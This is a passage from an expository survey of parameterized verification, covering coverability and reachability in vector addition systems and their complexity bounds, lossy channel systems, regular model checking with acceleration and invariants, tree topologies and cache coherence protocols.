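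### Where the long sequences come from

Dickson's lemma gives no limit on how long the search takes. A sequence has a rise if some element is at least as large in every counter as an earlier one. With a single counter, a sequence without a rise that starts at n has at most n + 1 elements. With two counters, a sequence without a rise that starts at (1, 0) can be arbitrarily long, because the next element can be (0, m) for any m, followed by (0, m − 1) and so on down to (0, 0).

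A search cannot make such jumps. Schmitz and Schnoebelen calculated that one step back in a broadcast protocol raises the largest entry by at most two. With any limit of this kind, there is a longest sequence for each starting size, but it can be extremely long. Suppose that the sequence starts at (1, 1) and that the largest permitted entry rises by one at each step. One possible sequence is

(1, 1), (2, 0), (1, 0), (0, 4), (0, 3), (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0).

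When the first counter drops to 0, the second can jump to the highest value permitted at that point, and that value rises as the sequence goes on. With a third counter, each reduction in that counter allows a new two-counter sequence that starts from larger numbers than the one before. Each further counter repeats the process. There is one counter for each local state of the template, and the resulting bound on the sequence's length is Ackermannian.

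Schmitz and Schnoebelen also give a small protocol whose runs grow very quickly. In their version, agents create new agents, which is equivalent here to drawing them from a large pool of idle ones. The protocol has the following moves.

- An agent in state c moves to a and brings an agent from the pool with it to a.
- An agent in q broadcasts m and retires. All agents in a move to c.
- An agent in r broadcasts d and moves to c. All agents that were in c move to q.

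If every agent in c makes its move before each broadcast of m, the number in c doubles each time. One agent in c and k agents in q therefore become 2^k agents in c, and broadcasting d moves all of these to q and puts one new agent in c. If the protocol starts with one agent in c, one in q and three in r, the number in q grows from 1 to 2, then 4, then 16. A fourth agent in r would raise it to 65,536, and a fifth to a number with 19,729 digits. Every run of this protocol ends, but a program that simulates every run to its end needs at least that many steps.

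This example shows only that runs can be very long. A better algorithm might still decide safety without following them. For rendezvous, the backward search itself is much faster than the general limit suggests. For broadcast, however, Schmitz and Schnoebelen explain that the problem itself is Ackermann-hard, so no algorithm can do fundamentally better. The proof uses a crowd as the memory of a counter machine:

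1. The crowd computes an Ackermannian number N and stores it as a number of agents in some state.
2. The crowd simulates a counter machine that uses these agents as its memory.
3. The crowd runs the computation of N in reverse, and an agent enters the bad state only if at least as many agents remain as there were at the start.

The crowd again has to guess when a state is empty. A wrong guess loses agents that the reverse computation cannot recover, so only a run without errors can pass the check. The check requires at least a certain number of agents, which makes it a coverability condition. The crowd is unsafe exactly if the machine halts within its memory.

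Each broadcast template has a cutoff, a number of agents beyond which no new safety violation appears, and an algorithm can compute it. But no primitive recursive function of the template's size gives an upper limit on the cutoff for all templates. If such a function existed, searching the instances up to that limit would decide safety faster than the lower bound allows.

### Searching forwards

A backward search can spend much of its time on configurations that never occur. In one of Abdulla's examples, agents must take a single lock before entering a critical section. The search for two agents in the critical section adds a configuration with two free locks and two waiting agents to its list, although the system has only one lock. The answer is still correct, since no initial configuration has two locks.

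*Forward Analysis for WSTS, Part II* (2012) reports that researchers generally consider forward procedures more efficient than backward ones. In some systems, a program cannot compute the predecessors, so the backward algorithm does not apply.

*Expand, Enlarge and Check*, a forward method by Geeraerts, Raskin and Van Begin (2004), searches with a limit k on the counts and raises it as necessary. For each k it makes two searches:

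- one through real configurations with at most k agents in each state, which can prove the system unsafe;
- one in which ω, meaning "any number", replaces every count above k, which can prove the system safe.

For the cache protocol, k = 1 is enough. The second search starts from (ω, 0, 0). Reads lead to (ω, 1, 0) and (ω, ω, 0), and a write leads from any of these to (ω, 0, 1). A read from there leads back to (ω, ω, 0). None of these vectors is at or above (0, 0, 2) or (0, 1, 1), so the protocol is safe.

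Counting up to a fixed limit can cause false alarms, as it did with the tickets, but here we can increase the limit k, and for every safe system some k is large enough to avoid them. The vectors that a crowd cannot cover form an upward-closed set with finitely many minimal members, so finitely many vectors whose entries are numbers or ω describe everything the crowd can cover. Once k is at least as large as every number in this description, the second search reaches only vectors that the crowd can cover.

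### Queues that lose messages

The method also works when something other than the number of agents is unbounded. Abdulla traces its combination of well-quasi-orders with backward search to a 1993 paper on *lossy channel systems*, finite programs that communicate through unbounded queues in which any message may get lost.

One configuration of a lossy channel system is below another if the programs are in the same states and deleting messages from the larger queue can produce the smaller one. Higman's lemma, the counterpart of Dickson's lemma for words, shows that this ordering is a well-quasi-order. The system is also monotonic, except that the larger configuration may need several moves to match one move of the smaller one, because it first has to lose its extra messages.

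Suppose a sender alternates between "open" and "close", starting with "open", and the receiver fails if it reads "open" twice in a row. The search works backward from the failed receiver with an arbitrary queue. Undoing a receive puts the message at the front of the required queue, so before the two reads the queue must contain at least "open, open". Undoing a send removes the last message from the required queue if it matches the message sent, and otherwise leaves the requirement unchanged.

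1. Undoing the send of the second "open" leaves the requirement "open".
2. Undoing the send of "close" changes nothing, since the queue is not required to contain "close".
3. Undoing the send of the first "open" leaves the empty queue.

The sender is now in its initial state, so the failure is possible. The fault occurs when the queue loses "close".

Coverability is even harder for lossy channels than for broadcast, and its complexity class for lossy channels is called hyper-Ackermannian. *The Complexity of Nested Reset Counter Systems* places both classes in an infinite series by studying counters that contain other counters. An ordinary counter has order one, a counter whose elements are ordinary counters has order two, and so on. The configurations are trees, and one tree is below another if it can be obtained from the other by deleting subtrees. For each fixed order, the backward search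 still finishes, even if the system can reset its counters. Coverability is complete for the Ackermannian class at order one, for the hyper-Ackermannian class at order two, and for a higher class at each further order. Before this result, researchers knew natural complete problems only for the first three classes in the series.

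## How much computation do the decidable cases cost?

In the worst case, checking even a safety property of a broadcast system takes Ackermannian time. For rendezvous systems with a leader, deciding whether some agent can reach a bad state takes exponential memory, while deciding whether all agents can finish takes Ackermannian time. Researchers settled the first of these rendezvous bounds in the 1970s and the second only in 2021.

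### From a crowd to a Petri net

A *Petri net* consists of places that hold tokens and transitions that move them. Each transition takes fixed numbers of tokens from some places and puts fixed numbers into some places, and it can occur only if the tokens it takes are there. To turn a rendezvous template into a net, we make a place for each local state and a token for each agent. In the earlier template with the states idle, ready, paired and alarm, a ready agent says "hello" to an idle one. The corresponding transition takes one token from idle and one from ready, then puts one into paired and one into ready. A leader is a single token with its own places.

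A *vector addition system*, or VAS, replaces places with counters and transitions with vectors. Each step adds one vector from a finite list, and no counter may fall below zero. With the counters in the order idle, ready, paired, alarm, the net effect of "hello" is (−1, 0, 1, 0). This vector no longer checks that a ready agent exists, because one agent leaves the ready state and another enters it. We can restore the check by adding (−1, −1, 0, 0) and then (0, 1, 1, 0), with a control state in between that permits only the second vector. A VAS with finitely many control states is called a VASS, and a d-VASS has d counters. *A Note on the Parameterised Complexity of Coverability in Vector Addition Systems* (Pilipczuk, Schmitz and Sinclair-Banks, 2025) describes how to translate between all three models.

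The control state can also store a leader's state. A system with a fifty-state leader and three-state users therefore needs only three counters, although it has more than fifty control states.

"Can an agent reach alarm?" is a coverability question with the target (0, 0, 0, 1), while "Can all agents finish?" is an exact reachability question. To leave the number of agents open, we add a first phase that creates any number of idle agents. For the second question, we also add a last phase that removes finished agents one by one. Then, for some number of agents, all of them can finish if and only if the system can end the last phase with every counter at zero.

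Coverability reduces to reachability if we let the system discard surplus tokens at the end. The reverse fails because exact reachability amounts to one zero test for each counter, as *Coverability in VASS Revisited* (Künnemann, Mazowiecki and colleagues, 2023) explains. *Reachability in VASS Extended with Integer Counters* (Bizière, Czerwiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that coverability becomes as hard as reachability if we add a single counter that can go below zero. Each transition changes this counter so that the sum of all counters stays zero. If no counter is negative at the end, they must all be zero.

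### Arbitrarily many agents as a number

Karp and Miller gave the first algorithm for coverability in 1969. It searches forwards and uses the symbol ω for "arbitrarily many", with ω + 1 = ω − 1 = ω.

1. Start from the initial vector, with ω for each state that may hold any number of agents.
2. Apply every possible transition to every vector found.
3. Compare each new vector with the earlier ones on the same path. If it is at least as large as one of them in every entry, and larger in some, replace the larger entries with ω.
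4. End a path when it returns to a vector it has already visited.

In the earlier example, the controller raises an alarm when it receives a third ticket, but only two agents hold one. Suppose the controller can also greet idle agents, which then move to the state *greeted*. We write the number of tickets collected, followed by the numbers of ticket holders, idle agents and greeted agents. Karp and Miller's algorithm starts from (0; 2, ω, 0). A greeting leads to (0; 2, ω, 1), which is larger only in the last entry, so the algorithm replaces it with (0; 2, ω, ω). Collecting the two tickets then leads to (1; 1, ω, ω) and (2; 0, ω, ω), where no ticket holders remain and the controller cannot raise the alarm. Counting agents only as none, one or many led to the wrong conclusion that it could. Karp and Miller's algorithm avoids this error by keeping the number of ticket holders exact, which it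 does because no run can increase that number.

Replacing an entry with ω is safe because additional agents never prevent a rendezvous, so the moves that raised the entry once can raise it again as often as necessary. The search ends because vectors are well-quasi-ordered, which means an infinite path would contain infinitely many vectors at least as large as an earlier one. Each of these either equals the earlier vector, which ends the path, or adds an ω, which can happen only once per entry.

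Esparza reports that the algorithm can take non-primitive-recursive time and memory, far more than the problem requires. Two methods from the previous section have lower worst-case time bounds on rendezvous systems. Bozzelli and Ganty showed that the backward search takes at most doubly exponential time, and Majumdar and Wang proved the same for *Expand, Enlarge and Check*.

### A small net that counts very high

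In 1976, Richard Lipton proved that coverability requires exponential memory in the worst case. He constructed nets that can count up to 2^(2^n), although the number of places grows only in proportion to n.

The construction has levels with the limits 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before. Every counter x has a partner, and the two always add up to the limit B of their level, so x is zero exactly if the partner holds B tokens. At the lowest level, a single transition can check this by removing two tokens and putting them back. At higher levels B is too large for that, so the net removes the tokens one at a time in two nested loops. Each loop runs as many times as the limit of the level below, so together they remove B tokens. The zero test of the level below detects when a loop is finished. If the net takes the branch for x being zero when it is not, it runs out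 of tokens inside the loops and gets stuck.

With these tests, a net can simulate a machine with three counters that go up to 2^(2^n). Deciding whether such a machine halts is at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential memory, so deciding coverability is too.

In a crowd with a leader, every token is an agent, and the agents have to fill the counters before the simulation starts. The fault therefore appears only in crowds of at least 2^(2^n) agents, which is about 4.3 billion for n = 5 and about 1.8 · 10¹⁹ for n = 6.

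### Short witnesses

Two years later, Charles Rackoff proved that exponential memory is also enough. He showed that if a system can cover a target, it can do so within a doubly exponential number of steps. The proof adds one counter at a time.

Suppose that whenever a system with d − 1 counters can cover its target, it can do so in at most L steps. Let T be a threshold high enough that a counter above T still meets its target after any L steps. Consider a system with d counters and a run that covers the target.

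- If no counter ever exceeds T, we can cut out every loop between two equal configurations. The run then has at most about T^d steps for each control state.
- If some counter exceeds T, the part before that moment has the same limit. For the part after it, we ignore the high counter and use a run of at most L steps that covers the target in the remaining ones. The ignored counter cannot run out in so few steps.

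Each new counter thus raises the previous bound to roughly the power d. If n is the size of the input with its numbers written in unary, the bound grows like n^(d!). Künnemann and colleagues lowered it to n^(2^O(d)), which matches the run length that Lipton's nets require. In Rackoff's argument, the configurations with low counters fill a cube with side T. The improved proof replaces the cube with much smaller regions.

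An algorithm can decide coverability by guessing a run step by step, storing only the current configuration and the number of steps so far, and giving up when it reaches the bound on the run's length. The stored numbers are at most doubly exponential, so they have at most exponentially many digits. The algorithm therefore needs only exponential space, and coverability is EXPSPACE-complete. Esparza adds that Rackoff's algorithm is not useful in practice.

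The bound also gives an algorithm that takes n^(2^O(d)) time, which is polynomial for any fixed number of counters. Künnemann and colleagues proved that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to 2^o(d) if the *exponential time hypothesis* is true. This hypothesis is the widely held assumption that testing whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be satisfied takes exponential time.

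Coverability can be hard even when the whole system is fixed. Pilipczuk and colleagues cite a result by Draghici, Haase and Ryzhikov, who found a single VAS for which coverability is PSPACE-hard when the only input is the start and target, written in binary.

### Deciding exact reachability

Sacerdote and Tenney published a partial solution to the reachability problem in 1977, and Ernst Mayr proved it decidable in 1981. Kosaraju (1982) and Lambert (1992) simplified the proof, and the algorithm is now called KLMST, after the initials of all five. Fu, Zheng and Yang (2025) give a recent version in *Reachability in Geometrically d-Dimensional VASS*.

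1. Guess a route, meaning the order in which the run passes through the strongly connected parts of the control graph. Within such a part, every control state can be reached from every other.
2. Write equations for the number of times the run takes each transition. Within each part, the run enters every control state as often as it leaves it, except at the two ends. The transitions together must turn the start vector into the target.
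3. If the equations have no solution, discard the route.
4. Check whether the run can first raise all its counters as high as we like, and whether the same is possible backwards from the target. If so, and if the equations allow every transition to occur arbitrarily often, the target is reachable.
5. Otherwise, some transition can occur only a limited number of times, or some counter has a limit. Replace the route with finitely many stricter ones that list the limited transitions one by one and store the limited counters in the control state. Continue from step 2.

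The equations track totals, so they can show that an odd number of agents cannot all finish if they can finish only in pairs. But they ignore the order of events. If all agents start idle and none can become ready by itself, "hello" never occurs, yet the equations allow it because the transition returns the ready token it takes. Step 4 deals with this problem. Once all counters are high, the run can take its transitions in almost any order without a counter falling below zero, and can then bring the counters down to their target values.

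How much computation the problem requires was still unknown for decades after Mayr's result. In 2019, Leroux and Schmitz proved an Ackermannian upper bound. Lipton's proof that the problem requires exponential memory remained the best lower bound for over forty years. In 2021, Czerwiński and Orlikowski, and independently Leroux, showed that the problem is Ackermann-hard, so the upper bound is essentially the best possible.

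Künnemann and colleagues describe a technique that Czerwiński and Orlikowski used, in which an extra counter performs a limited number of zero tests. Suppose a run must test counter x for zero twice. We add a counter z that starts at zero. Whenever x changes by one, z changes by two before the first test, by one between the tests, and not at all afterwards. At the end, z equals the value of x at the first test plus its value at the second. Neither value can be negative, so z is zero exactly if x was zero both times. With a hundred tests, z would at first change by a hundred whenever x changes by one.

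A single exact count at the end thus replaces all the tests. Coverability cannot demand this, because it accepts any larger value of z.

A leader and a crowd of agents can simulate such systems. The leader holds the control state, raises a counter by drawing an agent from a pool, and lowers it by returning one. Deciding whether, for some crowd size, the leader can finish with all other agents back in the pool is therefore Ackermann-hard.

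### The classes F_d

Researchers measure amounts of computation in this range with a sequence of functions. The first is f₁(n) = 2n. The value of each later function at n is the result of starting with 1 and applying the previous function n times.

| n | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |

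The function f₂ is 2ⁿ, and f₃ is a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below. The class F_d contains the problems solvable in time f_d, allowing for a faster transformation of the input beforehand. A problem is *elementary* if a tower of exponentials of some fixed height bounds its running time, so F₃, also called Tower, is the first class in this sequence that contains non-elementary problems. An Ackermannian function such as f_n(n) eventually exceeds every function in the sequence.

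For a fixed number d of counters, Leroux and Schmitz showed that reachability is in F_(d+4), and Fu, Yang and Zheng lowered this to F_d in 2024. The best general lower bound is that reachability with 2k + 3 counters is F_k-hard. For nine counters, this leaves a very wide gap between F₃ and F₉.

### Few counters

The next table gives the known bounds for reachability when the input is written in binary. An asterisk marks an upper bound that has appeared only in a preprint.

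| Counters | With control states (VASS) | Without (VAS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| 2 | PSPACE-complete | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| 3 | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE* | PSPACE-complete |
| 4 | PSPACE-hard, in F₄ | PSPACE-complete |
| 5 | PSPACE-hard, in F₅ | PSPACE-complete* |
| 6 | EXPSPACE-hard, in F₆ | PSPACE-hard, in F₃* |
| 8 | Tower-hard, in F₈ | PSPACE-hard, in F₅* |

Three counters and two control states, p and q, are enough for exponential growth. In p, the system can move tokens one by one from the third counter to the second. In q, it can remove a token from the second counter and add two to the third. Each return from q to p adds one to the first counter. Starting from (0, 0, 1), one full round can lead to (1, 0, 2), two to (2, 0, 4), and n to (n, 0, 2ⁿ).

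Until 2025, the best upper bound for three counters was Tower. Czerwiński, Jecker, Lasota and Orlikowski then proved that doubly exponential memory is enough. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) reduced this to exponential memory in *3-VASS Reachability is in EXPSPACE*. Both proofs bound the length of the shortest run by induction on the number of strongly connected parts it passes through. To bound runs through k parts, the earlier proof applied the bound for k − 1 parts twice, one application inside the other, which roughly squares the exponent with each added part. The new proof applies it only once. The new proof has been a preprint since July 2026, while the 2025 result appeared in refereed conference proceedings.

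Vector addition systems without control states (VAS) are easier to analyze because no state restricts which vector can be added next. If the counters are high enough, a run can take its transitions in a different order and still reach the same counter values. But Hopcroft and Pansiot showed in 1979 that a VAS can simulate control states with three additional counters, whose values are chosen so that a transition meant for another state would push some counter below zero.

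A VAS with five counters can therefore simulate any 2-VASS, so its reachability problem is PSPACE-hard. *Reachability in 3-VAS* (Kamiński and Lasota, 2026) proves that three counters are enough for PSPACE-hardness. *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability* (Chen, Fu and Zheng, 2026) gives the matching upper bound for four counters. Both papers have appeared in conference proceedings. The upper bound for five counters comes from an October 2026 preprint, *Reachability in Five-Dimensional Vector Addition Systems Is PSPACE-Complete* (Chen, Fu and Fu), whose main theorem is that the shortest run has polynomial length if the input numbers are written in unary. The exact complexity for two counters without control states is still open.

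Binary encoding matters less for crowds than the table suggests. A rendezvous moves two agents, so it changes no counter by more than two, and large numbers can appear only in the initial or target configuration. When all numbers are written in unary, reachability is NL-complete for a VASS with one or two counters and for a VAS with three or four. The new preprint extends this to five.

### What the bounds mean for a real protocol

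Worst-case bounds cover every template, including those designed to work as counting machines. An ordinary protocol may have nothing like Lipton's nested loops, so verifying it may take much less computation than the bound. The backward search on the three-state cache protocol, for example, ended immediately.

The number of counters has the greatest effect on the amount of computation, and this number depends on how many local states the users have. Künnemann and colleagues studied systems in which all counters stay below a fixed multiple of the input size n. A plain search of all configurations takes about n^(d+1) steps, where d is the number of counters. They showed that if a conjecture about finding certain patterns in networks holds, no algorithm can reduce the exponent below d − 2. Merging two local states of the users therefore saves more computation than removing several states from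 the leader.

Künnemann and colleagues report that many implementations of the backward search for coverability work well in practice. Esparza cites Delzanno, Raskin and Van Begin, and later Kaiser, Kroening and Wahl, who used coverability algorithms to verify the safety of many multithreaded programs. These are brief remarks in theoretical papers, with no figures on how often the tools run out of time or memory.

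The successful tools discard configurations that a simpler calculation shows are unreachable. In the earlier single-lock example, the backward search added a configuration with two free locks. But the number of free locks plus the number of agents in the critical section is always one, since taking the lock lowers the first number by one and raises the second by one. A linear arithmetic solver can detect that two free locks would violate this equation, so the search can drop that configuration and every configuration above it.

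Another simplification is to let a transition occur a fractional number of times. Ajdarów (2026), in *Reachability in Fixed-Dimensional Continuous VASS*, notes that reachability in these *continuous* systems is only NP-complete. As with counter abstraction, the simpler system allows extra runs, so a state that is unreachable in it is also unreachable in the real system, but a reachable one may not be reachable in the real system. For example, if three idle agents can finish only in pairs, all three can finish after one and a half meetings in the continuous system, which is impossible in the real one.

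## What can be done when agents stand in a line, ring or tree?

A counter vector doesn't record where the agents are, so it can lack the information needed to prove a property of a line. Suppose the first agent in a row holds a token, and the holder may pass it only to its right-hand neighbour. With five agents, the vector is always "one with the token, four without". This shows that there is always exactly one token, but not that the token never returns to the first agent, because every pass leaves the vector unchanged.

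*Regular model checking* keeps the agents' order by writing a configuration as a word with one letter per agent. If t stands for an agent with the token and n for one without, nntnn describes five agents, the third of which has the token. A finite automaton, which reads a word from left to right, represents the set of configurations it accepts, and this set may be infinite. In the row, the initial set is tn*, where n* means any number of n's, including none. Its automaton needs only two states. Reading t moves it from the initial state to an accepting state, where it can read any number of n's.

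### Moves as pairs of letters

A *transducer* is a finite automaton that represents moves. It reads the old word and the new word together, one pair of letters at a time. Abdulla, Jonsson and colleagues, in *A Survey of Regular Model Checking*, describe a transducer with three states for passing the token:

- In the initial state, it can read (n, n) any number of times, for agents to the left of the token. Reading (t, n), for the agent that gives up the token, leads to the middle state.
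- In the middle state, it can read only (n, t), for the right-hand neighbour that receives the token. This leads to the accepting state.
- In the accepting state, it can read (n, n) any number of times, for the remaining agents.

The transducer accepts (n, n)(n, n)(t, n)(n, t)(n, n), so the token can move from the third agent to the fourth, turning nntnn into nnntn. In a ring, the last agent can also pass the token to the first, so the transducer needs an extra path that starts with (n, t) and ends with (t, n). For a bare token in a ring, cutoffs settle many questions, but regular model checking can also handle systems without a cutoff. Transducers can express relations other than moves, such as which configurations an agent cannot tell apart, and *Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems (technical report)* (2021) uses them this way.

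Given an automaton for a set of words and a transducer for the agents' moves, a program can compute an automaton for all the words that one move can produce from that set. Repeating this gives the words that the row can reach after two moves, three moves and so on.

| Number of passes | Words reached |
|---|---|
| 0 | tn* |
| 1 | ntn* |
| 2 | nntn* |
| 3 | nnntn* |
| any | n\*tn\* |

The last line is the answer, but the search never reaches it. After k passes, it has found only the words with the token in one of the first k + 1 places. With a fixed number of agents, the search would end when the token reached the last agent, but here the number of agents is unlimited.

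### Jumping to the limit

*Acceleration* computes the effect of any number of moves at once. For example, a transducer for exactly three token passes has five states. It enters the middle three by reading (t, n), where the token leaves, moves through them by reading (n, n) twice, and exits by reading (n, t), where the token arrives. Merging these three states into one that can read (n, n) any number of times gives a transducer for one or more passes.

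Merging states usually also adds pairs of words that no number of moves could connect. The survey by Abdulla and colleagues describes conditions that prevent this, based on which inputs lead to a state and which lead from it to acceptance. In the token example, the same inputs lead to the states just after the token's departure, whatever the number of passes, and the same inputs lead from the states just before its arrival to acceptance.

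The accelerated transducer shows that the token never returns to the first agent, because it connects each word only to words with the token further to the right. It also helps with liveness: an infinite run must return to some configuration, so a program looks for reachable words that the accelerated transducer connects to themselves. There are none in the row, so the token cannot move forever, but there are some in a ring, where the token can go all the way round.

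*Widening* works on the sets of words instead. One pass turns tn\* into ntn\*, adding an n in front. A program can guess that this growth continues and propose n\*tn\*. It then checks that n\*tn\* contains the initial set and that a pass from any word in n\*tn\* leads to another word in it. Both conditions hold, so n\*tn\* contains every reachable word. In this example it contains only reachable words, but in general the guess may also contain unreachable ones.

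Esparza and Kreiker require a widening operator to return a set that contains the current set and all its immediate successors, and repeated use of it must reach a set that no longer grows. If the operator also adds only reachable configurations, they call it an acceleration, and the search gives an exact answer. Otherwise, the final set may include unreachable configurations, so a bad word in it may be a false alarm.

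Ahmed Bouajjani, Peter Habermehl and Tomáš Vojnar (2004) use the property being checked to decide which states to merge. Suppose the question is whether the last agent can ever hold the token, so the bad words are `n*t`. The automaton for `ntn*` can accept a bad word starting from its initial state or from the state after the first `n`, but not from the state after `t`. Merging the first two states gives `n*tn*` again. If the automaton for the bad words has k states, this rule distinguishes at most 2^k kinds of state, so the search must end. When the enlarged set contains a bad word, the program tries to trace it back to an initial word. If it can't, it starts again with a finer rule for merging. In the example it can, because the last agent does receive the token.

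### When the limit is out of reach

No method can compute the limit for every transducer. A single transducer can carry out the steps of a Turing machine, so the undecidability proof for rows of agents applies here too.

Some limits are easy to describe but not regular. Suppose two markers, x and y, start at opposite ends of a row and both move one place towards each other at every step. After k steps there are k agents to the left of x and k to the right of y. An automaton that recognises these words would need a different state for each k, so no finite number of states is enough. Dana Fisman and Amir Pnueli had a similar problem with Peterson's mutual exclusion algorithm for n processes, and used context-free languages, a larger class that can express that two such numbers are equal.

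Much more can be decided if a transducer for any number of moves is available. *Regular Model Checking for Systems with Effectively Regular Reachability Relation* (2025) takes this transducer as part of the input, so one can decide, for example, whether some run visits a given regular set infinitely often. The intended application is proving that something good happens with probability one in randomised algorithms, such as those for consensus.

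### Deleting the agents that block a move

Monotonicity guarantees that the backward search ends, but it fails when a move requires something of all the other agents. *Regular Model Checking without Transducers* (Abdulla, Delzanno and colleagues, 2007) proposed *monotonic abstraction* to get around this. If a move requires all other agents, or all those on one side, to satisfy a condition, the simplified system always allows the move and deletes the agents that violate the condition.

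After this change, a word can simulate any word obtained from it by deleting letters. Higman's lemma then guarantees that the backward search ends, as it did for queues that lose messages. The change does not affect broadcasts, rendezvous or conditions that require only that some other agent be in a given state.

Suppose an agent may enter its critical section only if no other agent is in one. The search starts from all words with at least two critical agents. In the simplified system, an agent that enters deletes any agent already inside, so entering never produces a word with two critical agents. Leaving the critical section cannot produce one from a word that had fewer. The search therefore ends, which proves mutual exclusion for every number of agents.

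As with other simplified systems, a proof of safety carries over to the original, but an error found in the simplified system may not exist in the original. Suppose a controller sends one agent into a state that no agent can leave, and then raises an alarm if that state is empty. The alarm can never go off in the original system. In the simplified system, the controller's test deletes the agent, in effect resetting the count to zero, and the alarm goes off. The method covers only safety, whereas regular model checking can also prove liveness.

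### Looking for an invariant instead

An *inductive invariant* is a set that contains all initial configurations and that no move leaves. If it contains no bad configuration, the system is safe, so one can prove safety without knowing exactly which configurations are reachable. A program can check these conditions for any proposed regular set, so the hard part is finding a set that meets them. In *Regular Model Checking Revisited*, Lin and Rümmer (2020) treat the invariant as an unknown that a synthesis program must find, subject to conditions that a solver can check. They report that this solved some benchmarks previously thought difficult.

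Such a search may never succeed, because a safe system need not have a regular invariant. *Regular Model Checking Upside-Down* (2022) avoids this by considering only invariants of a limited form. It computes the set of configurations that satisfy every inductive invariant of that form. This set is always regular and computable, though it may still contain bad configurations that the system cannot reach.

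In *Computing Inductive Invariants of Regular Abstraction Frameworks* (2024), Czerner, Esparza and colleagues extended this approach to many other forms of invariant, including the views used in view abstraction. They proved that deciding whether the remaining set contains a bad word is EXPSPACE-complete, and that the set's automaton can need a doubly exponential number of states. Their algorithm therefore builds only as much of the automaton as the safety proof requires. It always ends with either a proof or two configurations that no inductive invariant of the chosen form can separate. An engineer can use this pair to choose a more suitable form.

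### Invariants that people can read

In *Abduction of trap invariants in parameterized systems* (2021), Esparza, Raskin and Welzel look for short invariants that explain why a protocol is safe. A *trap* assigns each agent a set of local states, possibly empty, such that at least one agent is in its set at the start and no move can change this. In the row with the token, giving every agent the set {t} is a trap because some agent always has the token.

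The program heron finds traps in small instances and generalises them. One example is a simplified version of Dijkstra's mutual exclusion algorithm. An agent raises a flag and inspects the other agents' flags one at a time. If it finds another flag raised, it lowers its own and starts again. If it finds none, it enters the critical section. Other agents can act between any two inspections.

For any two agents, heron finds a trap that in effect requires at least one of them to have its flag down, to have not finished inspecting the other, or to have failed and be about to start again. This rules out both being in the critical section at once. The condition persists because an agent can get past another's flag only while that flag is down, and the other agent must raise its flag before beginning its own inspections.

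To generalise a trap, heron looks for three neighbouring agents that have the same set and that the trap doesn't refer to individually. It can then repeat this set any number of times. Three agents are enough because an inspection involves at most three: the one inspecting, the one it inspects and the next in line. So among four neighbours with the same set, at least one takes no part in a given move. If a longer trap failed, removing that agent would give a shorter trap that also fails. Algorithms with shared variables that point to agents need more repetitions.

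The last step is to check whether the generalised traps imply safety at every size. Esparza and colleagues proved that this check is undecidable for systems with one-by-one inspections, so heron uses automatic theorem provers for it. In their experiments, heron proved mutual exclusion for the full version of Dijkstra's algorithm and for three later algorithms, by Knuth, by de Bruijn, and by Eisenberg and McGuire. For each algorithm, it examined instances with at most nine agents and needed five to seven families of traps. The theorem provers took at most about a second per question. The total time ranged from 22 seconds to nearly 18 minutes, most of it spent analysing the small instances.

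*Formal Verification of Parameterized Systems based on Induction* (Xiu, 2025) describes a more recent program, wiseParaverifier, that also starts from small instances. The program looks for moves that lead out of a proposed invariant and uses them to find further conditions, which may combine "for all agents" with "there is an agent".

### Trees

In a tree, each agent communicates with its parent and its children. Regular model checking extends to trees, with automata that read trees instead of words, but again it may not finish. *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* (Delpy, Muscholl and Sutre, 2026) studies which restrictions make safety decidable when parents and children communicate by rendezvous. Safety here means that the agent at the root cannot reach an error state in any tree. Without restrictions, safety is undecidable because the tree can simulate a two-counter machine.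 Each branch is a row of agents, so two branches can store the two counters, with a special symbol at the end of each for the zero tests.

The restriction that works best limits the number of *phases*. A phase is a stretch of a run in which an agent communicates only with its parent or only with its children. This differs from the sending and receiving phases of broadcast networks. For example, in a program that collects web addresses, an agent goes through three phases. It receives an address from its parent, then passes the addresses it finds on that page to its children and collects their lists, and finally sends the combined list to its parent.

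| Restriction | Complexity of the safety question |
|---|---|
| None | undecidable |
| Fixed number of phases, any depth | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Number of phases given as input, any depth | 2EXPSPACE-complete |
| Depth 1, any number of phases | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Depth 2, any number of phases | between Ackermannian and hyper-Ackermannian |

2EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems solvable with doubly exponential memory. A tree of depth 1 is a leader with a crowd, so it has the same complexity as rendezvous with a leader. Depth 2 is much harder because the agents under each child form a separate crowd, so the root controls nested counters.

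The number of phases matters because an agent can use its children as memory. The root can have each of its children store a word of length ℓ, with one letter in each of that child's own children. The number of children storing a given word then acts as a counter, so there are exponentially many counters, one for each word. Delpy and colleagues use these counters to simulate a Petri net with exponentially many places, which shows that the problem is 2EXPSPACE-hard when the number of phases is part of the input.

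Limiting the phases can leave out some runs, so a fault that needs more phases than the limit goes unnoticed. If a template can never exceed the limit, as with the web program, no runs are left out and the answer holds for trees of every size.

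## How well have these methods worked on cache coherence and mutual exclusion?

McMillan (2001) wrote in *Parameterized Verification of the FLASH Cache Coherence Protocol by Compositional Model Checking* that cache coherence was perhaps the earliest commercial use of model checking. In 2004, Chou, Mannava and Park at Intel reported in *A Simple Method for Parameterized Verification of Cache Coherence Protocols* that the industry's standard check was still an exhaustive search with three or four caches.

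Cache coherence protocols make good test cases because each cache has only a few states, all caches run the same program, and a bug may appear only with more caches than a search can handle. Mutual exclusion algorithms have the same features.

### The test protocols

In a *snoopy* protocol, all caches share a bus and watch each other's requests, so each request acts as a broadcast. MESI and the three-state protocol are both snoopy.

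A *directory* protocol needs no shared bus. Each memory block has a home node that records which caches have copies and contacts them individually. Steven German devised a small protocol of this kind in 2000 as a challenge for verification researchers. A cache asks the home node for a shared or exclusive copy. If necessary, the home node tells other caches to give up their copies and waits for their acknowledgements. It then grants the request. This takes several messages, where a snoopy protocol uses a single broadcast, and other caches can act between the messages.

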